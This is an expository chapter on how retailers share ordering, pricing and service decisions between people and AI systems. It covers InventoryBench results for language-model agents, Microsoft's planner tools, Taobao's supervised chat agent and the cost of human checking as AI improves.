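An algorithm can teach people a better habit instead of advising them on each decision. Chen and colleagues describe work by Bastani and colleagues (2021), who used reinforcement learning to find short, understandable tips for people doing a series of related tasks. Players of a virtual kitchen-management game performed better with the tips. The method assumes that people are more likely to follow advice that asks for a small change to what they already do.

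In the festival store, one tip can be worth a lot. The manager dislikes leftovers, so when she works alone she orders 19 too few on both ordinary days and event days. If she learns to add 19 to whatever she would have ordered, average profit rises from 348 to 368. The store earns the same when the algorithm sets the order and she adds 30 for events, but with the tip it doesn't need to run the algorithm every night. The tip will go out of date, though, if she becomes less worried about leftovers. If she starts to order 100 on ordinary days instead of 90, adding 19 makes her order too much.

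Firms also train people to work with AI in general. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two ways of doing this with 388 employees of Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer. The researchers work for Microsoft, and all participants used its AI assistant, Copilot. The tasks involved writing documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about decisions on orders, prices or schedules.

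In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs. Of those working freely, 93 produced a document, compared with 71 of those following the procedure. The freely written plans scored an average of 15.6 out of 22, compared with 10.7 for the others.

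The procedure may not explain all of this gap. An AI model marked the documents and tended to reward length, and the pairs working freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for the pairs assigned the procedure. Adjusting for length cuts the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. The researchers also ran the free-form session in the morning and the procedure in the afternoon, although tiredness would need an unusually large effect to explain the whole difference. Many pairs did not manage to follow the procedure, because they couldn't connect or used Copilot separately. But even the 22 pairs who followed it as intended and produced a document scored only 12.5 on average.

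In the second task, employees worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI. Those who had followed the procedure were now trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" and practised refining its answers over several rounds. The rest had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The average scores, 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, did not differ significantly. More of the first group got full marks (77 per cent against 62), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents had reached the maximum. Only 45 per cent of the first group handed in a document, compared with 63 per cent of the second, so the difference could come from which employees finished.

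The procedure made people spend time on steps that might not have helped them, as did the six-step forecasting method that Chinese planners used with poor results on new products. A retailer that wants managers to discuss each order with an AI system should therefore first test the routine in a random half of its stores, and measure order quality, time taken and the number of unfinished orders.

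## Who should make the final decision when the AI is a language model?

Most of the ordering and pricing systems that researchers have tested in firms work from numbers, such as past sales and prices. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can reason over written context, for example that a product is swimwear and the date is in March. As an agent, it can also take actions, including placing the order, so the final decision on an order can go to an OR heuristic, a language model or a person.

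Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. They built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, and ran a classroom experiment in which people took part in the decisions.

### What a language model adds to an ordering rule

Each problem covers one product for about 50 periods. In each period, the decision-maker sees the stock on hand, the orders on their way and all past demand, then places an order. Each unit sold earns a margin, and leftover units incur a holding charge. If the product is out of stock, the sale is lost. In 720 of the problems, demand follows an invented pattern, such as a sudden jump or a slow decline. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 H&M products in 2019, with a description of each product and the real dates.

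The OR heuristic is a version of the order-up-to rule. It sets a stock target from the average and standard deviation of all past demand:

target = (1 + L) × average + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation,

where L is the promised delivery time in periods and z comes from the critical fractile. If demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25 and delivery takes four periods, the target is 500 for a fractile of 0.5, 547 for 0.8 and 592 for 0.95. The heuristic orders up to this target but caps any single order (at 141 here).

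The heuristic gives every past period equal weight, so it adapts slowly. In one pattern, average demand jumps from 100 to 200 in period 16, when the heuristic already has 20 observations at the old level. Its average is only about 133 after ten periods at the new level, and still about 163 at the last order of the run. Gemini 3 Flash, the small, fast Google model that Baek and colleagues used for their main results, adjusted within two periods. After demand of 273 and then 170, it recorded a lasting shift in its notes and planned for about 220.

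The model also used the product descriptions and dates. For a swimwear item, it predicted high demand in March and wrote in November that the season was over. The heuristic doesn't use text, and it starts with only five weeks of sales, which is too little to show seasonal patterns.

The difference is clearest when orders can be lost. In some problems, each order is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods, or never. For one strap top, the heuristic recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in stock or on the way. Gemini 3 Flash inferred that several shipments were lost, reduced the count to 390, and ordered 210 units.

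A firm wouldn't need a language model for that last step. An order that hasn't arrived has a one in three chance of being lost after one period and a one in two chance after two, and it is certainly lost after three. Anyone who knew the delivery pattern could add a line of code that writes off orders more than three periods old. Baek and colleagues accept that a better heuristic could handle many of these cases one by one, and they use the language model as a single method that can attempt all of them. Their results therefore show how much a model adds to a simple rule, and a firm with a good machine-learning forecast should expect a smaller gain.

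### Shifts that aren't there, and too much stock

The same tendency to find patterns makes the model worse when demand is steady. In one problem, demand varied randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After demand of 122, 121 and 145 in three successive periods, Gemini 3 Flash treated the rise as a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Random variation alone produces a value of 145 or more at least once in more than four out of five problems of this length. The planners who adjusted forecasts in response to random movements made the same mistake.

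The model also responds weakly to the critical fractile. Baek and colleagues measured how often each method had stock left at the end of a period. A method that accounts for the costs properly should have stock left much more often when the fractile is high.

| Method | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Model feeds heuristic | 59% | 64% | 69% |
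| Model may override heuristic | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Delivery delays prevent any method from matching the fractile exactly, so the change across each row matters more than the level. The heuristic's share rises by 13 percentage points and the model's by 3. The model holds plenty of stock regardless of the holding cost.

This can eliminate almost all the profit when storage is expensive. With steady demand, a four-period delivery time and a fractile of 0.5, the heuristic earned 52 per cent of the profit available to someone who knew future demand, while the model alone earned 1.5 per cent. With a fractile of 0.95, the heuristic earned 88 per cent and the model 84 per cent. Most retail products have a high fractile because an unsold unit costs little to keep for another week, so the habit does less harm there than with fresh food, where leftovers are expensive.

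### Should the heuristic or the model go last?

Baek and colleagues tested four arrangements: (1) the heuristic decided alone; (2) the model decided alone; (3) the model saw the heuristic's order and could override it; and (4) the model estimated demand and delivery time, and the heuristic calculated the order from those estimates. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* defines the score as profit divided by what perfect knowledge of demand and unlimited supply would earn. Losses count as zero, and no real method can reach 1.

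| Method (Gemini 3 Flash) | All problems | Immediate delivery | Four-period delivery | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 0.445 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model may override heuristic | 0.538 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Model feeds heuristic | 0.501 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The last three columns combine the detailed results for H&M products and invented patterns. (Baek and colleagues' text gives 0.218 for the bottom right figure, but their overall score of 0.501 implies 0.24.)

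When deliveries are reliable, the heuristic should make the final decision. If delivery is immediate, it turns a good forecast into exactly the best order, so the language model is most useful as a forecaster. If delivery takes four periods, the model does badly alone because it has to keep track of several orders at once. When deliveries are unreliable, the model should make the final decision, because the heuristic keeps counting lost orders as if they were on their way.

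Which arrangement does best overall therefore depends on the mix of problems. In a third of InventoryBench's problems, deliveries are unreliable and a quarter of orders are lost, which is a large share of such problems for a retailer. Letting the model override the heuristic does best overall as long as more than about a tenth of the problems have unreliable deliveries. A firm could choose the arrangement separately for each supplier.

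The model could also be allowed to correct the record of what is in transit. Suppose the target is 500 units, the store holds 40, and 450 are recorded as in transit. The heuristic orders 10. If 300 of those units will never arrive, the right order is 310, before any cap. In the tested design, the model could change the estimates of demand and delivery time but not this record. If it could remove the 300 units, the heuristic would calculate the right order, and every later order would also start from a correct record. Nobody has tested this version on InventoryBench.

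Demand patterns matter as well. The next table leaves out the unreliable deliveries.

| Demand | Heuristic alone | Model alone | Model may override | Model feeds heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Regular invented cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Gradual rise | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

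The model gained most where demand moved in one direction. It lost on invented cycles, which weren't tied to a product or a date, but gained on H&M products, whose seasons it could infer from their descriptions.

The system in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) also doesn't use the language model for the calculation. It is designed for small firms without optimisation experts. The language model asks the manager about costs and demand in ordinary conversation, and a conventional solver works out the inventory policy. Inventory costs were 32.1 per cent lower than when GPT-4o did the whole job. The "manager" in these tests was another AI model, trained to give the vague and inconsistent answers that people give, so the saving with real managers could be different.

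The final decision is also easier to verify when a heuristic makes it, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, as *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* points out. When a formula produces the order, a planner can see which estimate was wrong.

### Sixty-nine people and three products

For the classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues turned three H&M products into a computer game. Swimwear orders arrived immediately. Blazers and trousers took one period, but a quarter of the trouser orders never came. Each participant played all three products, each randomly paired with a different way of sharing the decision. The 69 participants completed 187 of a possible 207 games. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

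| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the heuristic's order | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the heuristic's order | 0.482 |
| Model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the heuristic's order, the model's order and its reasons | 0.534 |

People did best when they made each decision with the model's advice. They outperformed people who saw only the heuristic's order by about 0.07, and the model with occasional guidance by about the same amount. Both differences are statistically clear. They also outperformed the model working alone, by 0.052.

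With occasional guidance, which is close to oversight, the model scored slightly lower than without it, though the gap is within the margin of error. Participants gave advice such as "make more generous orders", which the model had to translate into quantities, whereas someone who set each order could type a higher number. A person overseeing a real system might do better with a control that changes a specific setting, such as a button that writes off a missing delivery.

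Participants changed the model's recommendations most right after demand jumped or fell. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In the trousers game, the model sometimes used the heuristic's count of orders that would never arrive, and participants increased later orders to compensate.

The model does the same things for the heuristic. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and language models reason in similar ways but make somewhat different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The participants had almost no private information, because they saw the same sales, dates and product descriptions as the model, plus only a photograph. Better models could therefore replace their contribution more easily than they could replace the store manager's knowledge of the festival, which no model can work out from sales data.

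The game was also easier than running a shop. Participants saw true demand even when they ran out of stock, and they managed one product at a time. Planners as busy as those at the British retailer would hardly have time to read a model's reasons.

### How many individuals gain, and what "human alone" means

A better average doesn't prove that any player did better with the model than both the player and the model would have done alone. Suppose half the players would score 0.4 without the model and half would score 0.6, while the model scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 0.55, which is 0.05 higher than for people or the model alone, even though each player has only matched the better of the two. The gain measured in the experiment was also about 0.05.

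To rule this out, Baek and colleagues define a person's gain as her score with the model minus her score alone or the model's score alone, whichever is higher. Nobody can observe this gain directly, because someone who has played the blazer game with the model can't then play it afresh without it. But the results of different people put a lower limit on how many gained.

Suppose that for 70 per cent of people, the better of the two separate scores is 0.5 or less, and that 60 per cent of people score above 0.5 with the model. The two shares add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of people must belong to both groups, and all of them gained. In general,

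share who gain ≥ (share at or below t without the combination) − (share at or below t with it),

for any score t. The researchers take the t that gives the largest difference. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and the true share may be higher.

The limit was 60 per cent for swimwear, 30 per cent for blazers and 36 per cent for trousers. Each estimate comes from a few dozen people, so the ranges are wide, at 36 to 81 per cent for swimwear and 12 to 58 per cent for blazers. The average individual gain was clearly positive only for swimwear, at 0.048, and was −0.012 for blazers.

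"Human alone" in these calculations means a person who could already see the heuristic's recommended order, so no decision in the experiment was strictly human-led. The result therefore concerns adding a language model to an arrangement that many firms already have. The heuristic probably helped people, and if so, the comparison is stricter than one with unaided people would have been.

The comparison is also too easy because the "AI alone" score is the model's average over 100 runs, and its answers vary between runs. In the blazer game, 70 per cent of the people without the model scored at or below that average. If everybody with the model had copied its orders exactly, about half would have beaten the average through luck, and the method would have given 70 − 50 = 20 per cent as the minimum share of people who gained. The actual figure of 30 per cent is not far above that. The same theorem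 can be restricted to gains above a chosen size, and a firm that uses it should set that size above the model's normal variation.

The automated system used for comparison was also the version that lets the model override the heuristic. For products with reliable deliveries, such as the swimwear and the blazers, the benchmark suggests that a version in which the model supplies inputs to the heuristic would have performed better.

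### Would stronger models change the answer?

The three models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, were already small, fast versions when Baek and colleagues tested them, and newer models have since far surpassed them. Results also differed among the three. Grok 4.1 Fast, like Gemini, did best when it could override the heuristic, scoring 0.514. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in all three arrangements, apparently because it tended to ignore the heuristic's advice. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap between a person who decides and a person who only guides.

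*SabreAgent* (2026) has since raised the best public score on the benchmark from 0.5380 to 0.6311 across all 1,320 problems, and it led for every combination of product type and delivery time. It uses language models when designing the ordering system, whereas the earlier methods consult a model every period. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) similarly asks a model to write a reusable rule for inventory, queues and the choice of which products to offer.

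One run of InventoryBench with a model in every period takes about 64,000 model calls, and a store with 25,000 products would need 25,000 calls each time it reviewed its orders. If a model writes a rule in advance, applying that rule takes no model calls. Code that the firm can inspect and test on past data then sets every order, so neither a person nor a language model makes the final decision on an ordinary order.

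SabreAgent improved on the best earlier method by 0.093, which is more than the 0.052 that people added to the model in the classroom. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so they don't prove that people would now add nothing. But people helped by catching shifts, seasons and lost orders that the model had missed, and a better system makes fewer such mistakes. Nobody has repeated the classroom experiment with a system this strong, so for now the finding that people should make each decision applies only to models like those tested.

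Language models have also run a simulated supply chain by themselves. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had them play the Beer Game, a teaching exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler and others each order from the next firm up the chain. Human players usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up. Agents built on reasoning models such as GPT-5 adapted to changing conditions, kept costs low and overcame the effect. Their success depended on the choice of model, the limits on what it could do, the data it shared and the wording of its instructions.

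A better AI doesn't always improve the results of the people who work with it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects, each done with an AI. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI raises total output because she can spend less time on each project and complete more. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too quickly as it improves, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, total output still rises, but more slowly. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a firm should show planners a new model's track record when it replaces the old one.

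### Microsoft's planners ask the model and keep the solver

Microsoft uses a language model in its cloud business but doesn't let it make supply decisions. An optimisation program plans which supplier provides each group of servers, when the servers arrive and where in a data centre they go. Planners who know the business but not the mathematics check that the plan meets the company's needs. They often couldn't tell why the program had chosen a date or a supplier, and had to ask its engineers, which could take days.

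Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, describe the system that now answers many of these questions:

1. A planner types a question, such as what it would cost to deliver some servers a week earlier.
2. The system adds similar questions with correct answers and sends everything to the language model.
3. The model writes a small piece of code, which usually adds or changes one constraint in the optimisation.
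4. The solver calculates a new plan, which the system uses only for comparison with the current one.
5. The model explains the difference in ordinary language.

The company does not have to pass its data through the model. The version that Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe used GPT-4 and was about 90 per cent accurate. Microsoft estimates that it saved planners around 23 per cent of the time they spent investigating such decisions. A second tool compares successive demand plans and reports who changed what and why. This used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. Menache, Pathuri and colleagues (2025) present the same case to managers in *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management*.

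These figures measure time, and Microsoft hasn't shown that the plans improved. At 90 per cent accuracy, a planner who asks 50 questions a week gets about five wrong answers. Some will be hard to spot, because the solver will have correctly answered a slightly different question. If a planner asks whether a factory could be used "better", she could mean at lower cost or with higher output, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that the model should ask which. It could also state the constraint it added, so the planner can check that it matches what she meant.

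In 2025, language models were thought to write whole optimisation models reliably only for simple supply chains. Newer language models are much better at this, but a complete optimisation model is still far harder to check than one added constraint.

### Taobao's supervisors step in when the agent fails

At Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, a language model acts by itself, with people ready to take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers chosen at random supervised an AI agent that talked directly to customers in chats the system judged suitable, about 6 per cent of the total. They handled their other chats themselves, and the remaining workers handled every chat themselves.

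The suitable chats became about 15 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. The results depended on whether and why a person took over. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
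|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a question beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

(The paper reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, which overstates large falls. The lengths here are converted, so its 64.6 per cent fall becomes 48.)

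People could rescue a chat when the AI lacked an ability, though it took some extra time, but they mostly couldn't when the customer was already angry. The software alerted workers to angry customers late in the conversation, and those who took over then wrote fewer messages, replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in without being alerted did so earlier. It is plausible that earlier intervention helps, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Customers who get angry with an AI may be people who would have been unhappy with a human too, and matching on recorded characteristics can't fully allow for that.

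About two thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from conversations that the AI finished alone, with each group's fall weighted by its share of chats. The failed rescues were therefore also not the main reason for the lower ratings. Customers whose chats the AI finished alone got their problems solved about as often, so the paper attributes their lower ratings to how the AI communicates, which a better alarm wouldn't change.

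Chats that the AI never handled were slightly shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher, probably because supervisors switched between conversations less often. These were 94 per cent of all chats, so the small gain outweighed the larger loss on the AI's chats, although the overall change in ratings was not statistically clear. A firm that measured only the AI's chats would have missed the main benefit. If a separate team supervised the AI, alarms might get faster responses, but the improvement in the other chats could disappear.

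Alibaba also tested the more cautious arrangement, in which a person decides with advice from the AI. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave service workers an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the worker could use, change or ignore. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, the assistant spared workers and customers routine communication. No experiment has compared the assistant with the agent on the same chats.

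A bad order from an ordering agent is easier to fix than a bad conversation with a customer, because a planner can cancel the order before the lorry leaves without offending the supplier. The system therefore needs to flag suspicious orders before they become binding. If it flags them only when the goods arrive, the planner has to deal with harm already done, like a worker who takes over a conversation with an angry customer.

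The Taobao agent dates from 2024, and its successors handle far more. Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Giants Step Up AI Rollouts to Boost Sales* (2025) reports that Alibaba's customer-service AI handled 300 million queries around the 2025 Double 11 sale and was reducing human intervention by 20 per cent a year. During the same sale, Alibaba's AI allocated 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) of coupons, and shoppers were 15 per cent more likely to buy than under earlier methods. Coupons are a form of pricing, and no team of people could approve that many individually.

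On earnings calls in 2026, executives of the American retailers Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's described their companies' use of chatbots, predictive models and agentic AI systems, as Gross (2026) reports in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping*. Such general descriptions don't reveal what an agent may order without approval. An investor or supplier would need to know the largest order the agent can place, which products and suppliers it covers, and when it needs a person's approval. A retailer that can't answer those questions about its own agents has left the final decision to the software by default.

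## How much human checking is worth paying for as the AI improves?

A retailer that lets an AI agent place orders can have a person approve them first. The retailer pays the reviewer whether or not she finds a mistake, and she finds fewer mistakes as the agent improves.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a planner can look at each of the agent's orders before it goes to the supplier. Checking an order is worthwhile when

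chance the order is wrong × chance she corrects it × cost of the error > cost of her time + chance the order is right × chance she spoils it × harm from spoiling it.

Suppose a bad order costs the store 60 and the person checking orders corrects 70 per cent of the bad ones. Each check takes her a minute and a half, which costs 0.75. She also spoils 2 per cent of the good orders, at a cost of 35 each.

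| Agent's error rate | Gain from corrections | Her time and wrong changes | Net gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.20 | 1.38 | +2.82 |
| 5% | 2.10 | 1.42 | +0.69 |
| 2% | 0.84 | 1.44 | −0.60 |
| 1% | 0.42 | 1.44 | −1.02 |

Checking every order is no longer worth the cost once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.4 per cent. A firm that ignored the wrong changes checkers make would put this threshold at 1.8 per cent and keep paying for checks too long.

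The same limit applies to large orders. If a bad order costs 3,000 and a wrong change costs 1,750, the cost of the planner's time hardly matters, but the break-even rate only falls to about 1.7 per cent because her mistakes cost more too. If the agent gets 98.5 per cent of these orders right, checking them loses money even if her time is free. The firm would do better to find a planner who makes fewer wrong changes. If she wrongly changed one good order in 500 instead of one in 50, the break-even rate would be 0.2 per cent.

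The firm can also check fewer orders. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes the growing practice of pairing AI agents with separate "AI judges" that score their decisions. Suppose the agent gets 2 orders in 100 wrong, and a judge flags 60 per cent of the bad orders and 5 per cent of the good ones. The planner then checks about 6 orders in every 100, and one in five of those is wrong. For every 100 orders, checking only the flagged ones gains about 42, while checking all 100 loses 60. But a judge built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes, just as a person adds little when she and the AI rely on the same information.

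The firm should measure how often its planner corrects errors, because the rate can be much lower than 70 per cent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 test questions on which an AI was unsure of its answer. The AI's suggestion was adopted by 77 per cent of participants when it was right and by 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the right answer only 29 per cent of the time. Correcting an order is easier than correcting a test answer, because the planner only has to get closer to the right quantity.

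### Why people check less carefully when errors are rare

The table assumes that the planner stays equally alert as the agent improves. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in high-stakes settings, reports that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the planner corrects only 45 per cent of errors when one order in 20 is wrong, a check gains 1.35 and costs 1.42, so checking every order already loses money at that error rate.

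People also speed up when they come to trust an algorithm. In *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment on service work by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, participants with a good algorithm and many customers worked especially fast in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice. This helped because the algorithm was better than they were, but the same habit would let its mistakes through. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which recruiters who received a better AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those who received a worse one.

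This is not necessarily careless. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who weighs the value of finding out more against the effort it takes. In its example, a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having a mild condition, a 60 per cent chance of a moderate one and a 10 per cent chance of a severe one. Treatment gains 1 in a mild case, loses 3 in a moderate one and gains 3 in a severe one. Without AI, the doctor investigates, and her decisions produce an average gain of about 0.36 per patient before subtracting her effort.

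Now an AI identifies every severe case perfectly. She treats those patients, which earns 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. Telling mild from moderate among the rest is no longer worth her effort, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are about 18 per cent worse, but she is better off because the effort she saves outweighs the loss in results. A firm that doesn't benefit from the saved effort is worse off.

### What attention costs the firm

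Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

The bonus needed to motivate careful checking rises as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose a careful check takes the planner effort equivalent to 1 in pay and catches 95 per cent of errors, and each error costs the firm 3,000. The firm can't see how carefully she checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the order turns out right. If the AI gets one order in ten wrong, careful checking raises her chance of the bonus by 9.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 1 / 0.095 = 10.5. If the AI gets one order in a hundred wrong, careful checking raises her chance by only 0.95 points, so the bonus has to be at least 105.

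| Agent's error rate | Bonus for a right order | Cost per order with checks | Cost per order without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 25 | 300 |
| 1% | 105 | 107 | 30 |

The costs include the errors that get through. With the better agent, the firm should stop checking, even though a careful check would still prevent losses of 28.5 at an effort cost of 1. The worse agent with a planner has the lowest cost in the table.

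Knowledge at Wharton lists this among the rational responses to the paradox, along with delaying adoption and relying on the AI alone. It works here only because the planner catches more than 90 per cent of errors. If she caught 90 per cent or fewer, the better agent alone would let through no more errors than the worse agent with her checking. It would also stop working once an agent got only one order in a thousand wrong, because unchecked errors would then cost 3 per order.

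The bonus is so expensive because the firm pays it for every good order, including the many that were already good. The firm could instead plant a wrong order among every 20 and pay the planner 21 for each planted one she catches. Her expected bonus is then about 1 per order, which covers her effort no matter how accurate the agent is. She could collect it by flagging every order, so the firm would also have to charge her for false alarms. The planted orders must look like the agent's real mistakes, and the firm must cancel any she misses.

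The right to decide can also motivate people. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a firm whose AI makes choices closer to the firm's interests than its employee does. The employee has to make an effort to learn about the options, and a firm that wants that effort is more likely to let her decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

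Suppose a store manager will ask around about local events only if she sets the order. What she learns is worth 5 per order, and her dislike of leftovers costs the firm 3, so the firm gains 2 by letting her decide. If the AI then gets a calendar of events, which reduces the value of what she learns to 2, the firm should let the AI decide.

### A better AI and a worker who overrates it

In Qi and Wang's model, a better AI can lower output because of the worker's incentives, even though she wants as many successes as possible. Each project takes a fixed time to set up. The AI attempts it, and the worker then spends t hours reviewing the result and fixing errors. She has to review every project because she can't tell in advance which ones the AI got wrong.

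chance of success = 1 − (chance the AI fails) × e^(−t)

number of projects = hours available / (set-up time + t)

The next table assumes a worker with 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour. The worker who overrates the AI thinks it is three times as capable as it is, which in this model means she cubes its failure rate. If it fails 80 per cent of the time, she thinks it fails 51 per cent of the time.

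| AI succeeds alone | Overrating worker believes | Successes with an accurate belief | Successes when she overrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 27% | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| 20% | 49% | 35.6 | 22.6 |
| 35% | 73% | 40.4 | 35.0 |
| 50% | 88% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the worker who judges it accurately reviews each project for 49 minutes, and the worker who overrates it reviews each for 3 minutes. The second worker completes far more projects, but most of them fail, and she would do better without the AI. Once the AI's success rate reaches 50 per cent, neither worker reviews anything, so her error no longer matters. The danger of overrating an AI is greatest on tasks where it looks impressive but still usually fails.

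Output dips only if she greatly overrates the AI and keeps doing so as it improves. If she overrates it only slightly, output keeps rising. Qi and Wang argue that such beliefs persist because the same AI does well on some tasks and badly on others, and new AIs often arrive within months. The model treats a failed project as worth nothing, but a bad order loses money, so skipping the review would do more harm in ordering than the table shows.

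The firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker doesn't, so the firm wants more review per project than she chooses, even when she judges the AI's quality accurately. When overrating the AI lowers output, it lowers profit even more sharply. Slightly underrating it can raise profit, because the worker's extra care brings her closer to what the firm wants. Correcting her belief is therefore safe when she overrates the AI, but can reduce profit when she slightly underrates it.

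Qi and Wang also consider charging workers for part of the AI's cost, which makes them review more. This works when the AI is cheap, but when it is expensive, the charge can discourage workers from using the AI at all.

### When checks form a queue

Customers may have to wait while someone reviews the AI's work. According to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, Legros and de Véricourt (2025) found that a busy service may need more staff before AI helps, sometimes so many that adopting it is unprofitable.

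The same AI advice can be worth having on a quiet day and not on a busy one, because the time spent reading it lengthens waits much more when a worker is busy. In a standard queueing model, if 8 customers an hour arrive at random and a worker takes 6 minutes on average to serve each one, she can serve 10 an hour. The average customer then spends 1 / (10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, waiting and being served. If reading the AI's advice adds one minute per customer, she can serve only 8.6 an hour, and the average rises to an hour and three quarters. With 3 customers an hour, the extra minute would raise it only from about 9 minutes to 11.

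Automating the easy cases may free less time than expected. Suppose four of the eight customers have easy problems that take 3 minutes each and four have hard ones that take 9, which makes 48 minutes of work an hour. An AI then handles the easy customers alone and passes on the hard ones after trying to help. If the worker spends 2 minutes reading each conversation it passes on, she has 4 × 11 = 44 minutes of work, so the AI saves her only 4 minutes although it handles half the customers. If the AI tries for longer and she needs 4 minutes to read each conversation, she has 52 minutes of work, more than she had without it.

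Yang, Li, Roet-Green and Xu (2026) study such handoffs between AI and staff in *When Better AI Hurts*. In the arithmetic here, the harm comes from an AI that handles the short cases and hands over the others only after a long attempt. If it recognised the hard cases and passed them on without attempting them, she would have 36 minutes of work. Chats at Taobao also ran longer when the AI couldn't answer a question and a person had to take over.

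AI can also increase the number of things to check. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps applicants send them. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, it still approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

### Spending a fixed checking budget

A firm that knows how accurate its AI and its staff are on each kind of decision can work out where people's time is most useful. With a new system, the firm doesn't have this information yet and gets it by checking.

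Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a firm that has AI predictions for many tasks and can pay for a limited number of human answers to correct them. If the firm knew how hard each task was, the ideal number of answers would be proportional to

√(importance × variation the AI leaves unexplained / cost of an answer).

A task that matters four times as much should therefore get twice as many answers. In a real survey of 68 questions, the hardest question had ten times as much unexplained variation as the easiest, so it should get about three times as many answers.

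Their algorithm learns how difficult each task is as it spends the budget. Each answer improves the estimate for its task and also shows how far the AI tends to be from people there. The algorithm puts the next answer wherever it could reduce the error most for its cost, favouring tasks it knows little about. In a simulation with 2,000 answers, it came within 3.4 per cent of the ideal allocation's target, while spreading the answers evenly missed by 36.4 per cent. To match the accuracy of an even spread, it needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer answers in the simulations, but only up to 4.5 per cent fewer in the real survey.

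The method estimates averages, such as typical demand for a product group, and doesn't catch individual mistakes. A firm could use it to find out where its AI is unreliable and then apply the checking calculation to each group. The gain in the survey was small, so a firm whose products are similar in difficulty and value could check the same number of each.

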